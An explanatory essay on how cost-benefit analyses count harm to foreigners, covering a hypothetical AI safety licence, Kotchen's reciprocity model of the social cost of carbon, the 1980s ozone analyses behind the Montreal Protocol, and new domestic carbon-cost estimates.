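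The answer changes if Americans care about foreigners' safety rather than their overall welfare. An American might want Kenyans to be safe from AI even if Kenyans would prefer cheaper AI products. Economists call this paternalistic altruism. Kenyans' own willingness to pay does not include it, so adding it is not double counting. Dana thinks concern for victims of floods and heat waves is probably paternalistic. He also points out that double counting cannot arise in a domestic-only analysis, because it leaves out what foreigners would pay. The safest course is therefore to include residents' concern for foreigners in the domestic total, and to include it in the global total only if a survey has isolated their concern for safety.

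### One value for every life, or values scaled to income

Two of the models behind the US social cost of carbon scaled the value of a life to income; FUND used 200 times income per head. Rowell reports that the results came to about $4.7 million for a Canadian and $90,000 for an Indian, compared with the roughly $9 million that US agencies used for an American. By contrast, the US military in some operations gives the safety of foreign civilians at least as much priority as that of its own personnel. *Conclusions on the Symposium* (2015) calls the usual way of valuing foreign lives "atheoretic and opaque".

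Scaling the value of a life by income makes sense when the people protected also pay for the protection. If Kenyans had to buy safety at American prices, they would have less left for food and medicine, which they might need more. When Americans pay for the licence, Kenyans bear only their share of the $15 billion cost that falls abroad. Defenders of scaling can reply that $10 million would save far more Kenyans if Americans spent it on vaccines. That is a good reason not to use an AI licence as foreign aid, but it is a poor reason to expose Kenyans to a danger that American companies create.

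Anthoff and Tol, in *How should governments evaluate climate change impacts on foreigners?*, call adding up local money values "simple but wrong". One correction is to use equity weights, which the working group rejected for carbon. In a country with a tenth of American income, the scaled value of a life is $1 million. If an extra dollar is worth ten times as much there, the weighted value returns to $10 million. The same weights must apply to costs, as Gayer and Viscusi insist. If the licence's $15 billion cost abroad fell entirely on people that poor, it would count as $150 billion, and the licence would still pass the cost-benefit test for both disasters.

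The table shows the licence's net benefit under each treatment of foreigners, without equity weights. In rows with a fraction, that fraction multiplies both the value of deaths avoided abroad, at $10 million each, and foreign costs.

| How the analysis counts people abroad | Worldwide disaster | Disaster abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −$26 billion | −$60 billion |
| At 1/2,000 of an American | −$25 billion | −$59 billion |
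| At one-eighth of an American | +$71 billion | −$12 billion |
| In full, with values scaled to income | +$59 billion | −$25 billion |
| In full, with one value for every life | +$745 billion | +$318 billion |

For the licence to pass a cost-benefit test in the case of the worldwide disaster, Americans need to value a foreign life at about a thirtieth of their own. For the disaster abroad, they need to value it at about a sixth, which is more than the average Dana derives from foreign aid. If the value of a life depends on income, the licence fails for the disaster abroad even when foreigners have full standing. An official who wants the analysis to support a $60 billion licence against that disaster must therefore defend using nearly the same value for every life, or argue that a country may not endanger foreigners in this way even if the costs of preventing it exceed the benefits.

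## When self-interest favours counting harm abroad: the case of carbon

A government that cares only about its own residents can still have reason to act as if it counted harm abroad. If American emissions cuts lead other countries to cut theirs, Americans gain from the foreign cuts too. The interagency working group gave this as one reason for its global carbon figure in 2010. *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2018) works out how strong the foreign response would have to be to justify a global figure on domestic grounds.

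### When nobody responds

Each country in Kotchen's model gains from its own emissions, because burning fuel is cheaper than avoiding it, and suffers from the whole world's emissions. Let x be a country's own emissions and Y everyone else's. B(x) is what the country gains from emitting x, and a is the damage it suffers from each tonne, wherever the tonne comes from. Then:

net gain = B(x) − a × (x + Y)

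Suppose the country chooses its own emissions, x, and takes other countries' emissions, Y, as given. Each extra tonne is worth less to it than the one before, so it keeps emitting until the last tonne is worth a, its domestic social cost of carbon. Kotchen assumes that damage rises linearly with total emissions, so this stopping point doesn't depend on how much other countries emit.

Adding up every country's domestic social cost of carbon, a, gives the global social cost, A. The world does best if each country stops emitting when its last tonne is worth A to it. Kotchen sets A at $40, the US government's central figure for a tonne emitted in 2015. The American part of that is $4.24, averaged across three climate models. A US government that counted only domestic damage would therefore let a factory emit a tonne worth $10 to the company, even though the tonne does $40 of damage worldwide.

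A draft with the same title, Kotchen (2016), shows the problem with two identical countries and made-up payoffs:

| | B counts domestic damage | B counts global damage |
|---|---|---|
| A counts domestic damage | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 1 |
| A counts global damage | A gets 1, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by counting only domestic damage. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B counts global damage, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

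Real countries differ, and some would lose even if everyone cooperated. Kotchen simulated the switch from domestic to global values using a model by the economist William Nordhaus that divides the world into 15 countries and regions. Emissions fell by 22 percent, and India gained the most, but China, South Africa and Eurasia ended up worse off. China made 26 percent of the cuts, and the model assumes that cutting emissions is especially costly there. The winners gained enough to compensate the losers, but without such payments the losers would have no selfish reason to agree.

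### The reciprocity rate

Now suppose that other countries do respond. If a country cuts one tonne and the others cut r tonnes because of it, the world's emissions fall by 1 + r tonnes. The country pays only for its own tonne, but it avoids damage of a on every one of them. Its best carbon value is therefore:

value = a × (1 + r)

If no other country responds to American cuts, the reciprocity rate, r, is zero and the best American value is the domestic one, $4.24. If other countries match the cuts tonne for tonne, r is 1 and the best American value is $8.48. To justify the full $40, r must be about 8.4, because the $35.76 of damage that falls abroad is about 8.4 times the domestic $4.24.

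A rule that cuts American emissions at a cost of $20 a tonne easily fails a cost-benefit test that uses the best American value of $4.24 a tonne. It passes on domestic benefits alone if each tonne cut at home brings about at least 3.7 tonnes of cuts elsewhere. But if the rule drives factories abroad and foreign emissions rise by a quarter of a tonne for each tonne cut at home, the best American value falls to $3.18.

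The number of tonnes of foreign cuts needed per domestic tonne for the full global value depends on how much of the damage falls at home. The working group put the American share at between 7 and 23 percent, which means 13 tonnes at the lower share and 3.3 at the higher. South Africa suffers less than 1 percent of the damage in Kotchen's figures, so it would need more than 99. Kotchen's shares are modellers' assumptions, not measurements. Agarwala and Tol (2026) have since published new national estimates, in which the average cost closely follows income per head.

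As with the AI licence, counting foreign responses does not give foreigners standing. At a reciprocity rate of 8.4, the whole $40 would be a benefit to Americans. Howard and Schwartz note that US agencies do not count what other countries spend on reciprocal cuts. That is correct in a domestic-only analysis, but a global analysis that counted the benefits of those cuts would also have to subtract their cost.

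Kotchen acknowledges that a country may be wrong about how others will respond. He answers that assuming no response is just as arbitrary, and perhaps less plausible when governments openly make their promises conditional on one another's. That is a fair defence of looking for a rate other than zero, but it doesn't show which rate to choose.

### Why other countries might respond

One possible reason is that governments negotiate repeatedly. Suppose the two countries in the table choose again in every round, and both count global damage until one of them cheats. After that, both count only domestic damage forever. The threat is credible because counting only domestic damage is each country's best choice once it expects the other to do the same.

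A country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 1, and 2 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 1 each time. Cooperation lasts if the later losses outweigh the immediate gain, which with these payoffs means that a benefit in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same benefit now. For that to hold, the other country has to retaliate within about 23 years at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, or within about 10 years at 7 percent.

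The negotiations also have to be likely to continue. Countries update their pledges under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, about every five years. If unrelated events had a 40 percent chance of ending the talks before each new round, cooperation would barely survive at a discount rate of 3 percent and would fail at 7 percent.

Cooperation also requires that governments not know which round will be the last, or they would cheat in that round and then have no reason to cooperate in the one before. They must be able to see what the others emitted. And every country has to prefer cooperation to the alternative, which China, South Africa and Eurasia would not at $40 unless somebody paid them. Kotchen points out that the Paris Agreement has a timetable for new pledges, rules for sharing information and money for poorer countries, which correspond to several of these conditions.

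Even when all these conditions hold, the result shows only that cooperation is possible. If every country expects the others to count only domestic damage in every round, none gains by doing otherwise, so that outcome is also stable. In his 2016 draft, Kotchen mentions the common complaint that almost anything can happen in a repeated game, but replies that this is useful here because it means countries are not stuck with their domestic values.

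Howard and Schwartz are more optimistic. They favour tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a country copies the other's last move. It has done well in many experiments, and it is more forgiving than retaliating for ever, so one mistake need not end cooperation. They also cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players in industrialised countries usually offer about half, and they often reject offers of less than a fifth. Howard and Schwartz infer that the United States would win more cooperation if other countries thought it was being fair. But they admit that economists disagree about which game best describes climate negotiations and how such negotiations are likely to end.

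### The value each country would choose for everyone

Kotchen also asks which carbon value each country would pick if every country had to use it. He called the answer the "strategic" social cost of carbon in 2016 and the "preferred" one in 2018.

A higher common value makes a country cut more of its own emissions, which costs it money. It also makes every other country cut more, and those cuts are free to the country doing the choosing. If emissions fall in a straight line as the value rises, the result is the reciprocity formula again, with the foreign response set by the agreement:

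preferred value = a × (1 + foreign tonnes cut for each tonne cut at home)

This equals multiplying the global value by the country's share of the damage and dividing by its share of the cuts. A country that suffers 20 percent of the damage and makes 10 percent of the cuts would want a value of $80, twice the global figure of $40. It wants the higher value because it ignores what the extra cuts cost everyone else. Small island nations are in this position, since they have much to lose from climate change and few emissions to cut.

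A country in the opposite position wants less than $40, though always more than its own domestic damage. In Kotchen's simulation, the preferred values run from $13 for Eurasia to $91 for India, with almost equal numbers of countries and regions above and below the global value. If each had one vote, the result would be $45, the value Brazil prefers. Weighting votes by economic output would give $46, and weighting them by population would give $51. In a later draft from the same year, Kotchen used the voting shares of three branches of the World Bank and got between $46 and $54, while the Bank was using $30 for its own projects.

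The majority votes come close to the true global value, but UN climate negotiations work by consensus. The highest value that leaves no country worse off than if everyone counted only domestic damage is $21. Above that, Eurasia would be better off with no agreement. So a deal that every government could accept without side payments would use about half the global value, which is still five times the American domestic value. Kotchen also assumes that countries keep to the value they agree on.

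### What other governments have done

Howard and Schwartz looked for evidence of reciprocity in American regulation and diplomacy. They found 83 rules, plans and similar decisions by six federal agencies between January 2009 and July 2016 that used a social cost of carbon or methane. The Department of Energy, which made more than half of them, always reported a domestic figure as well. A government can therefore show other countries that it considers global damage while still reporting the domestic result to its own citizens.

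Officials said openly that they hoped to influence other countries. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described the global figure as a kind of proxy for domestic benefits plus the policy changes it would bring about abroad. Michael Greenstone, the council's former chief economist, said that the United States had spent 15 to 20 years asking other countries to go first and that this was not working. He added that the United States would probably drop its rules if it learned that China would never cut its emissions. EPA had argued similarly in 2008, under President George W. Bush, that American decisions affect how much other countries cut.

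These statements show what American officials intended. To assess how other countries responded, Howard and Schwartz compared carbon prices around the world. Germany and Sweden valued a tonne emitted in 2030 at $167 to $168, more than three times the US figure. Most countries with a carbon tax or an emissions permit market had prices above a rough estimate of the damage a tonne would do within their own borders. China, India and Japan were the main exceptions.

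High carbon prices in other countries are weak evidence that those countries are responding to the United States. Howard and Schwartz accept that governments may tax carbon partly to raise money, and Sweden introduced its tax in 1991, long before the US government had a global estimate of carbon's cost. Their better examples are Canada, which had long followed the American estimates, and Mexico, which agreed in 2016 to align its method with those of the United States and Canada. The IMF also based its carbon value on the American one. In these cases the American method influenced the methods others chose. However, Americans benefit only if others cut their emissions, and using the same number in an analysis does not by itself cut them.

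The United States could gain a lot from other countries' emissions cuts. Howard and Schwartz estimate that it would gain between $54 billion and $544 billion from 2015 to 2030 if other countries kept the pledges they made before the Paris conference. The estimate measures the gain from those cuts, but not how many of them depend on what the United States does.

### Foreign pledges for each American tonne

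Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas*, tried to measure reciprocity. They compared each country's Paris pledge with the International Energy Agency's November 2014 forecast of its emissions, published just before most of the pledges, and treated the gap as the promised cut. Of the 99 countries they examined, 77 had made pledges that the researchers could convert into tonnes. Twenty of those 77 had promised no cut below the forecast.

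The United States had promised to cut 1.35 billion tonnes in 2030. Other countries had promised about 5.26 billion, or 3.9 tonnes for each American tonne. The ratio was 2.5 to 3.0 for the updated pledges of 2020 and 2021, and 7.0 to 10.8 for pledges for 2050.

The next table puts these ratios into Kotchen's formula, using his domestic value of $4.24. The last column assumes that half of the foreign cuts would have happened whatever the United States did.

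| Pledges | Foreign tonnes per American tonne | US value if all foreign cuts are a response | US value if half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Paris pledges, for 2030 | 3.9 | $21 | $13 |
| Updated pledges, for 2030 | 2.5 to 3.0 | $15 to $17 | $10 to $11 |
| Pledges for 2050 | 7.0 to 10.8 | $34 to $50 | $19 to $27 |

Even if American action prompted all the foreign cuts, the pledges for 2030 would justify only about half of the $40 global value. The rule that costs $20 a tonne would barely pass under the first Paris pledges and would fail under the updated ones.

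An earlier paper, *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US*, from Rhodium Group, the research firm where Houser and Larsen work, put the ratio at 6.1 to 6.8. With the first Trump administration's domestic value of $8.52 a tonne, that ratio gives $60 to $67, very close to the government's global figure of $62. The paper added up emissions cuts from 2015 to 2030 and compared them with a forecast that assumed no new climate policies. The later ratio of 3.9 gives only $42 from the same domestic value, so the close match with the global figure depended on the choice of forecast and period.

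### Did the United States cause the foreign cuts?

Gayer and Viscusi, the main critics of the global figure, call reciprocity "elusive". Resources similarly argues that, because of free-riding, nobody can be sure other countries will follow. Houser and colleagues themselves warn that their estimates are not causal, because nobody can observe a world in which the United States made no pledge.

A deeper problem with using the ratio to measure influence is that it rises when a country promises less. If the United States had promised half as much and other countries' promises had stayed the same, the ratio would have doubled to 7.8, making the United States look twice as influential. A country that promised to cut only 10 million tonnes would have a ratio of about 660. Every country can also claim all the others' cuts in this way, so the same tonnes count many times.

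The ratio would equal the reciprocity rate if none of the other countries would have made their pledges without the United States. Some evidence supports this. President Obama and President Xi of China announced their targets together in November 2014, after nine months of talks, and said they hoped to inspire others. By the start of the Paris conference a year later, 151 countries had announced targets. But governments had already agreed in 2013 to prepare pledges before Paris, so many of the 151 would probably have announced something anyway. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, also took effect in 2005 even though the United States had rejected it.

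The timing of later pledges is also evidence against a large American effect. China and the European Union were among the first big emitters to update their targets, before President Biden announced the new American target in 2021. The European Union raised its target in December 2020, when the United States had just left the Paris Agreement and EPA was still counting only domestic damage. Howard and Schwartz had warned that a return to domestic figures could put foreign cuts at risk, and in this case it did not. However, Biden had already won the election, so European leaders may have expected the United States to rejoin.

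To analyse the costs and benefits of a single rule, an agency needs to know how much that rule would change foreign emissions, rather than how much the whole American pledge would. Other governments might respond strongly to American membership of a treaty but hardly at all to an efficiency standard for commercial refrigerators. A high rate would be easier to justify for a rule that was essential to meeting the pledge than for one that made little difference to it.

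### Pledges that countries do not keep

The Paris pledges are voluntary, and Americans benefit only from the cuts that countries actually make. If the United States met its first pledge for 2030 in full and other countries delivered half of theirs, the ratio would fall from 3.9 to about 2 and the American value from $21 to $13, even if every foreign cut was a response to American action.

Houser and colleagues studied pledges because actual emissions also reflect recessions, fuel prices and new technology, which makes them hard to interpret. If a country meets its target because solar panels became cheap, the United States did not cause its cuts. Rhodium Group reported that China, the European Union and Japan appeared to be on track for their first targets, but this does not show why.

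According to The Regulatory Review's *The Case Against Using Global Benefits to Set U.S. Climate Policy* (2014), Gayer and Viscusi conclude that the Clean Air Act cannot justify counting global benefits unless all countries reciprocate. That may be a reasonable reading of the statute, but self-interest does not require every country to reciprocate. In Kotchen's formula, partial reciprocity justifies a partial increase, and it makes no difference to Americans whether the tonnes cut abroad come from 5 countries or 150.

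An agency could therefore keep a domestic-only analysis and add a reciprocity rate, with a range to show the uncertainty. The American value is $4.24 at a rate of zero and $12.72 at a rate of 2. A rate of 2 assumes that American action caused about half of the cuts in the first Paris pledges and that countries will keep those pledges, which is possible but generous. Reaching the full $40 would require a rate more than four times as high, which the pledges for 2030 do not come close to supporting.

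## The ozone layer: a worldwide harm that the United States analysed for itself

By Kotchen's figures, the United States bears so little of the damage from carbon dioxide that costly cuts are worthwhile for Americans only if other countries respond. In the 1980s, American officials reached a different result for ozone-depleting gases, which also spread around the world. They counted only effects on Americans and assumed that no other country would respond, yet controls still appeared to be worth much more than they cost.

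### How spray cans cause skin cancer abroad

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of them.

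Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and contributes to cataracts. The two main CFCs last about 64 and 108 years in the air, according to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), so winds have time to spread them everywhere. CFCs from a spray can used in Chicago thin the ozone over Sydney as well as over Chicago. The harm is worldwide but uneven, because light-skinned people are much more prone to skin cancer.

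The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina described the danger of CFCs in 1974, when Americans used almost half of the world's supply. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that American consumers then cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and that EPA banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Most European governments adopted only voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFCs. American action prompted little reciprocal action abroad for nearly a decade.

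### What officials counted

By the spring of 1987, governments were negotiating a treaty and the Reagan administration was divided. EPA wanted deep cuts, while OMB was sceptical. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for the Domestic Policy Council, said the aim should be a policy whose benefits outweigh its costs.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers had just estimated both. Moore (1987) calculated in a one-page memo, *Ozone Background Paper*, that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. The council valued this at $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths.

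EPA published a preliminary analysis in December 1987 and the final one in August 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty required a freeze on CFCs, then a cut of 20 percent, rising to 50 percent by 1998. It also required a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. EPA compared three futures: no controls, the Protocol, and one in which the United States made the Protocol's cuts and no other country did anything.

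EPA counted US residents born before 2075, followed their health until 2165, and added up costs until 2075. It valued each death avoided at $3 million, increased that value with income by about 1.7 percent a year, and discounted at 2 percent. The two rates nearly cancel, so a death in 2060 counted for at least two-thirds as much as a death in 1988. EPA also assumed that Americans who were not white would get no extra skin cancer, so they had standing but added nothing to the largest benefit.

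| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Extra US skin cancer deaths | 3.74 million | 2.53 million | 0.09 million |
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Benefits per dollar of cost | – | $65 | $170 |

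*Money in 1985 dollars, compared with no controls.*

By acting alone, the United States would have prevented 1.2 million American deaths and gained $65 for every dollar spent. If industry had adopted substitutes slowly, the cost would have risen to $40 billion and the return would have fallen to $34 per dollar.

Sunstein prints the same dollar figures, taken from Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*, but links them to a projection of more than five million deaths by 2165. That projection includes people born after 2075, whom EPA left out of these dollar totals. The correct number of deaths for the table is 3.74 million.

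### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Almost all of these deaths lay far in the future. Only about 66,000 of the 3.74 million would have been among Americans alive at the time, and the United States could have prevented about 21,000 of those by acting alone. Those lives were worth roughly $50 billion after discounting. Unilateral controls would therefore probably have passed a cost-benefit test even if EPA had ignored everyone not yet born, though with a benefit-cost ratio nearer 2 to 1 than 65 to 1.

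The discount rate mattered for the same reason. Raising it from 2 to 6 percent cut the value of the deaths avoided by the Protocol from $3,440 billion to $54 billion. Under EPA's least favourable combination of assumptions, a 6 percent discount rate and $2 million per life, the United States acting alone would still have gained $19 billion in benefits at a cost of $5 billion.

Sunstein derives rough worldwide figures from a 1997 Canadian study, with benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion, a lower ratio than in the American figures. Including more people cannot explain the lower ratio. The worldwide estimate stops in 2060, before most of the deaths in EPA's projection, and values each death avoided at only about $1 million.

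Critics thought EPA exaggerated the danger. *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, objects to a later and even larger estimate, arguing that nobody has measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet radiation. The lack of a measured rise is weak evidence about what would have happened without controls, because governments did cut emissions. The science of the time also underestimated some of the damage. EPA's models had failed to predict the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised* (1991) that, according to the agency's head, the layer over the United States had thinned by 4 to 5 percent, not the 1 to 3 percent in earlier studies. Even if EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone sixtyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

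### Why the United States still wanted a treaty

By acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. As other countries used more CFCs, the American share of emissions would have shrunk, and by 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as with no controls. The table makes the two outcomes look somewhat closer than they would have been, because EPA capped the loss at 50 percent, the limit of its model. Even so, a treaty would have raised the American benefit by $2.2 trillion at no extra American cost.

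The United States therefore gained by cutting CFCs whatever others did, and gained more if they joined in, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Many other governments had less reason to act. A small country's own cuts would barely affect the ozone above it, and a country where most people have dark skin had less to fear from skin cancer. India and China also pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 percent of the CFCs.

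Leakage was also a danger. DuPont, the largest producer, warned that factories could move to countries outside the treaty. To counter this, the Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later to stop importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from those countries.

Such restrictions become more powerful as membership grows. Suppose that joining costs a country $80 million more than it gains in health, and that losing trade with each member costs it $4 million. Staying out is cheaper when there are 10 members, but joining is cheaper once there are more than 20, even for a government that cares nothing about ozone. The Protocol's starting conditions helped, because it took effect only once 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

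Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear goal and credible sanctions and enforcement. However, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008), he warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country can stop importing CFCs at little cost, but it would hurt itself by banning all imports made with fossil fuels.

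Poorer countries also received concessions. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a limit for ten years before making cuts, and richer countries paid into a fund that Sunstein puts at $400 million initially. EPA estimated that if no further developing countries joined, about 60,000 more Americans would die, a loss valued at $60 billion, than if about two-thirds of the developing world took part. If the payments secured that participation, the benefit to Americans alone was 150 times the initial fund, so the fund was well worth paying for even if a donor counted only its own residents.

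### Did the analysis matter, or did DuPont?

Sunstein argues that domestic costs and benefits largely explain American policy on ozone. He quotes a senior participant who called the Council of Economic Advisers' study a major break in the administration's internal dispute. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which prominent analyses predicted would bring the United States a net loss even if every country complied. Some economists now claim that the United States would gain from cutting its carbon emissions even if no other country did, but officials in the 1990s did not have those estimates.

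*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment on his paper, replies that national totals are a poor guide to political action, because national policy does not always follow them. The history of CFCs gives this view some support. In 1986, before the council's memo, DuPont endorsed an international freeze as work on substitutes progressed. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American producers hoped to sell the replacements abroad. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

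Britain is the best evidence that industry mattered. Most Britons were light-skinned and so had much to gain from a treaty, yet their government resisted deep cuts. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had great influence over British policy. The company later saw a market in substitutes, and European governments came to support a complete phase-out.

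The two explanations overlap, since cheap substitutes both reduced industry's opposition and kept EPA's cost estimate at $21 billion. The timing suggests that the formal analysis played a limited role. It cannot explain why DuPont changed sides, and EPA's own analysis came too late to affect the signing. The council's memo may still have determined how hard American negotiators pushed, because some officials wanted only a freeze.

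### Would AI precautions pass as easily?

Controls on CFCs were cheap because people did not want CFCs for their own sake, and a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stresses that climate change comes from a much broader set of activities than ozone depletion does, and advanced AI may likewise have uses throughout the economy. Precautions could be as cheap as new coolants if developers can make safe models that do nearly everything the dangerous ones would do, but they will cost far more if safety means waiting years for useful products.

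The AI licence from the earlier sections returns 57 cents to Americans for each dollar they spend, compared with $65 for acting alone on CFCs. To match that return at the same cost of $60 billion, the licence would have to lower the chance of a worldwide disaster by about 1 in 870, rather than 1 in 100,000. But a precaution can return far less than the CFC controls and still be worth having.

Domestic benefits also sufficed for CFCs because many Americans were exposed and American emissions caused much of the danger. Exposure would be even greater in an AI disaster that kills everyone, but small in one that strikes mainly abroad. The American contribution to the danger depends on how much of the risk comes from American developers. By acting alone on CFCs, the United States could prevent a third as many American deaths as the whole Protocol would. A country with few of the leading AI developers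 could not expect to do as well alone, no matter how many of its people were in danger.

Trade restrictions may also work less well for AI. They could deter a company that wants to sell its models abroad, but a government that builds AI for its own army does not need foreign customers.

Ozone depletion differs from AI catastrophe most in how well people understand the harm. Doctors had treated skin cancer for generations, and researchers could compare cancer rates in sunny and cloudy places. EPA estimated that 1 percent more ultraviolet exposure would cause about 2 percent more cases of squamous cell cancer, a common skin cancer. Nobody has comparable data on how a safety test changes the chance of losing control of an AI system. EPA's conclusion would hold even with a sixtyfold error, but estimates of what an AI precaution achieves could easily be wrong by more than that.

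Governments could also measure the ozone layer and correct their mistakes. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, because a 50 percent cut no longer looked like enough. An AI regulator could tighten its rules after accidents or failed safety tests, but it could not measure a fall of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of catastrophe, or wait for the catastrophe to find out whether its rules were too weak.

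## Unilateral decarbonisation: new estimates of the domestic cost of carbon

Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $226 of damage to the United States and $216 to the European Union. They call this the domestic cost of carbon, another name for the domestic social cost of carbon. Kotchen's figure for the United States was $4.24. At the new values, both economies would gain by cutting more than 80 percent of their emissions even if nobody else did anything. Carbon would then resemble the ozone case, in which the United States gained by acting alone.

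### The test for acting alone

Bilal and Känzig use the rule that Kotchen derived for a country whose cuts prompt no response abroad. The country makes its cheapest cuts first and stops when:

cost of the last tonne cut = damage that tonne would have done at home

The estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide costs Americans $226 is new, but the costs of avoiding or removing a tonne are not. If an American power company can avoid emitting a tonne for $60, the cut is worth making. Removing a tonne from the air by machine isn't worth it, because that costs more than $240.

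### Comparing hot years instead of hot countries

Most earlier researchers compared countries. In The Ink's *Climate change just became solvable because of math* (2024), Bilal gives the example of a year that is hot in Britain but not in Germany, after which economists check whether British output falls behind. Such comparisons suggest that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1 to 3 percent. But they miss any harm that both countries suffer, such as drought caused by warm oceans, because neither country's output then falls behind the other's.

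Bilal and Känzig's longer companion paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. In it, they compare years in which the whole world was hotter or cooler than expected. Temperature and output have both risen for decades, so a simple correlation would not show whether one affects the other. Bilal and Känzig therefore predict each year's global temperature, oceans included, from temperatures at least two years earlier, and call the gap between the actual and predicted temperature a shock. Most shocks are between 0.1 and 0.2°C, and they come from volcanic eruptions, solar cycles and El Niño, an irregular warming of the Pacific. The researchers then track output per head for ten years after each shock, controlling for recessions, oil prices and interest rates.

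A global temperature shock scaled up to 1°C lowers output per head by 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent. The world stays about half a degree warmer for several years after the shock, so this loss reflects more than one hot year but less than permanent warming. To estimate the effect of permanent warming, Bilal and Känzig divide the total loss of output over the decade by the total extra warmth. For example, if output averaged 10 percent below normal while temperature averaged half a degree above normal, permanent warming of 1°C would lower output by 20 percent. Their estimates run from 20 to 34 percent, depending on the data and method. When they use each country's own temperature instead of global temperature, they get 3 percent.

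They attribute much of the difference to extreme weather. A 1°C global temperature shock is associated with a fivefold rise in days of extreme heat and increases of 15 percent in drought, over 50 percent in extreme rain and nearly 40 percent in extreme wind. Local shocks are associated with much smaller changes. Together with local temperature, these four kinds of weather account for roughly half of the lost output.

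Cool, rich regions lose output too. The loss peaks at close to 10 percent in both North America and Europe, though neither estimate is precise. This matters for a domestic-only analysis because extra damage confined to the tropics would have left the American figure nearly unchanged.

### From lost output to $226 a tonne

For the domestic figures, Bilal and Känzig estimate the American and European responses separately. They use a standard growth model in which warming makes workers and machines less productive, and households adjust how much they save and invest. They choose the productivity loss so that the model reproduces the observed fall in output. After a brief shock of 1°C, productivity drops by 4 to 5 percent at most and then slowly recovers. They add one tonne of carbon dioxide to a climate model, feed the resulting warming into the growth model, and discount the losses at 2 percent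 a year.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. One tonne warms the planet by a little over half a trillionth of a degree. In the American model, output falls by about 25 percent per degree in the long run. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so the tonne costs Americans about $4 a year. A permanent loss of $4 a year is worth $200 today at a discount rate of 2 percent.

When damages are estimated from local temperature, the same model gives $22 for the United States and $28 for the European Union. The new figures are about ten times as large for the United States and eight times as large for the European Union.

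These estimates are also uncertain. The companion paper's global figure is $1,207 a tonne, with a 95 percent interval of $399 to $2,015. If the American figure were uncertain in the same proportion, its interval would be about $75 to $377. The low end is slightly below $80, the average cost per tonne that Bilal and Känzig use for American climate policies.

### How much each economy should cut

To turn these values into a level of cuts, Bilal and Känzig use a cost curve from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. They apply it to both economies because they had no comparable curve for Europe. The curve assumes cuts are made gradually by 2050. Since later cuts prevent later damage, Bilal and Känzig lower the domestic values to $182 for the United States and $174 for the European Union. At those values, the United States should decarbonise 86 percent of its economy and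 the European Union 84 percent. That includes nearly all the available emissions cuts in electricity and transport, and some building insulation and hydrogen.

Cutting the first 23 percent of emissions costs nothing on this curve, so it would be worth doing even if warming were harmless. Accounting for damage from warming would justify cutting another 63 percentage points in the United States with the new estimate and another 7 with the old one, for totals of 86 and 30 percent. The claimed tenfold difference in decarbonisation refers to these additional cuts, not the totals.

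The curve is nearly straight, so the extra cuts would cost about half as much as the damage they prevent.

### Few observations, and doubts about cause

The world has only one temperature record, and with 60 years of data and effects that take six years to peak, a few episodes can strongly influence the result. In a conference discussion of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Lazarus (2024) tested this by leaving out one year at a time. A cold shock before the boom of the late 1960s and a hot one before the recession of the early 1980s both strengthened the result. The effect was about half as large when estimated with only post-1980 world data.

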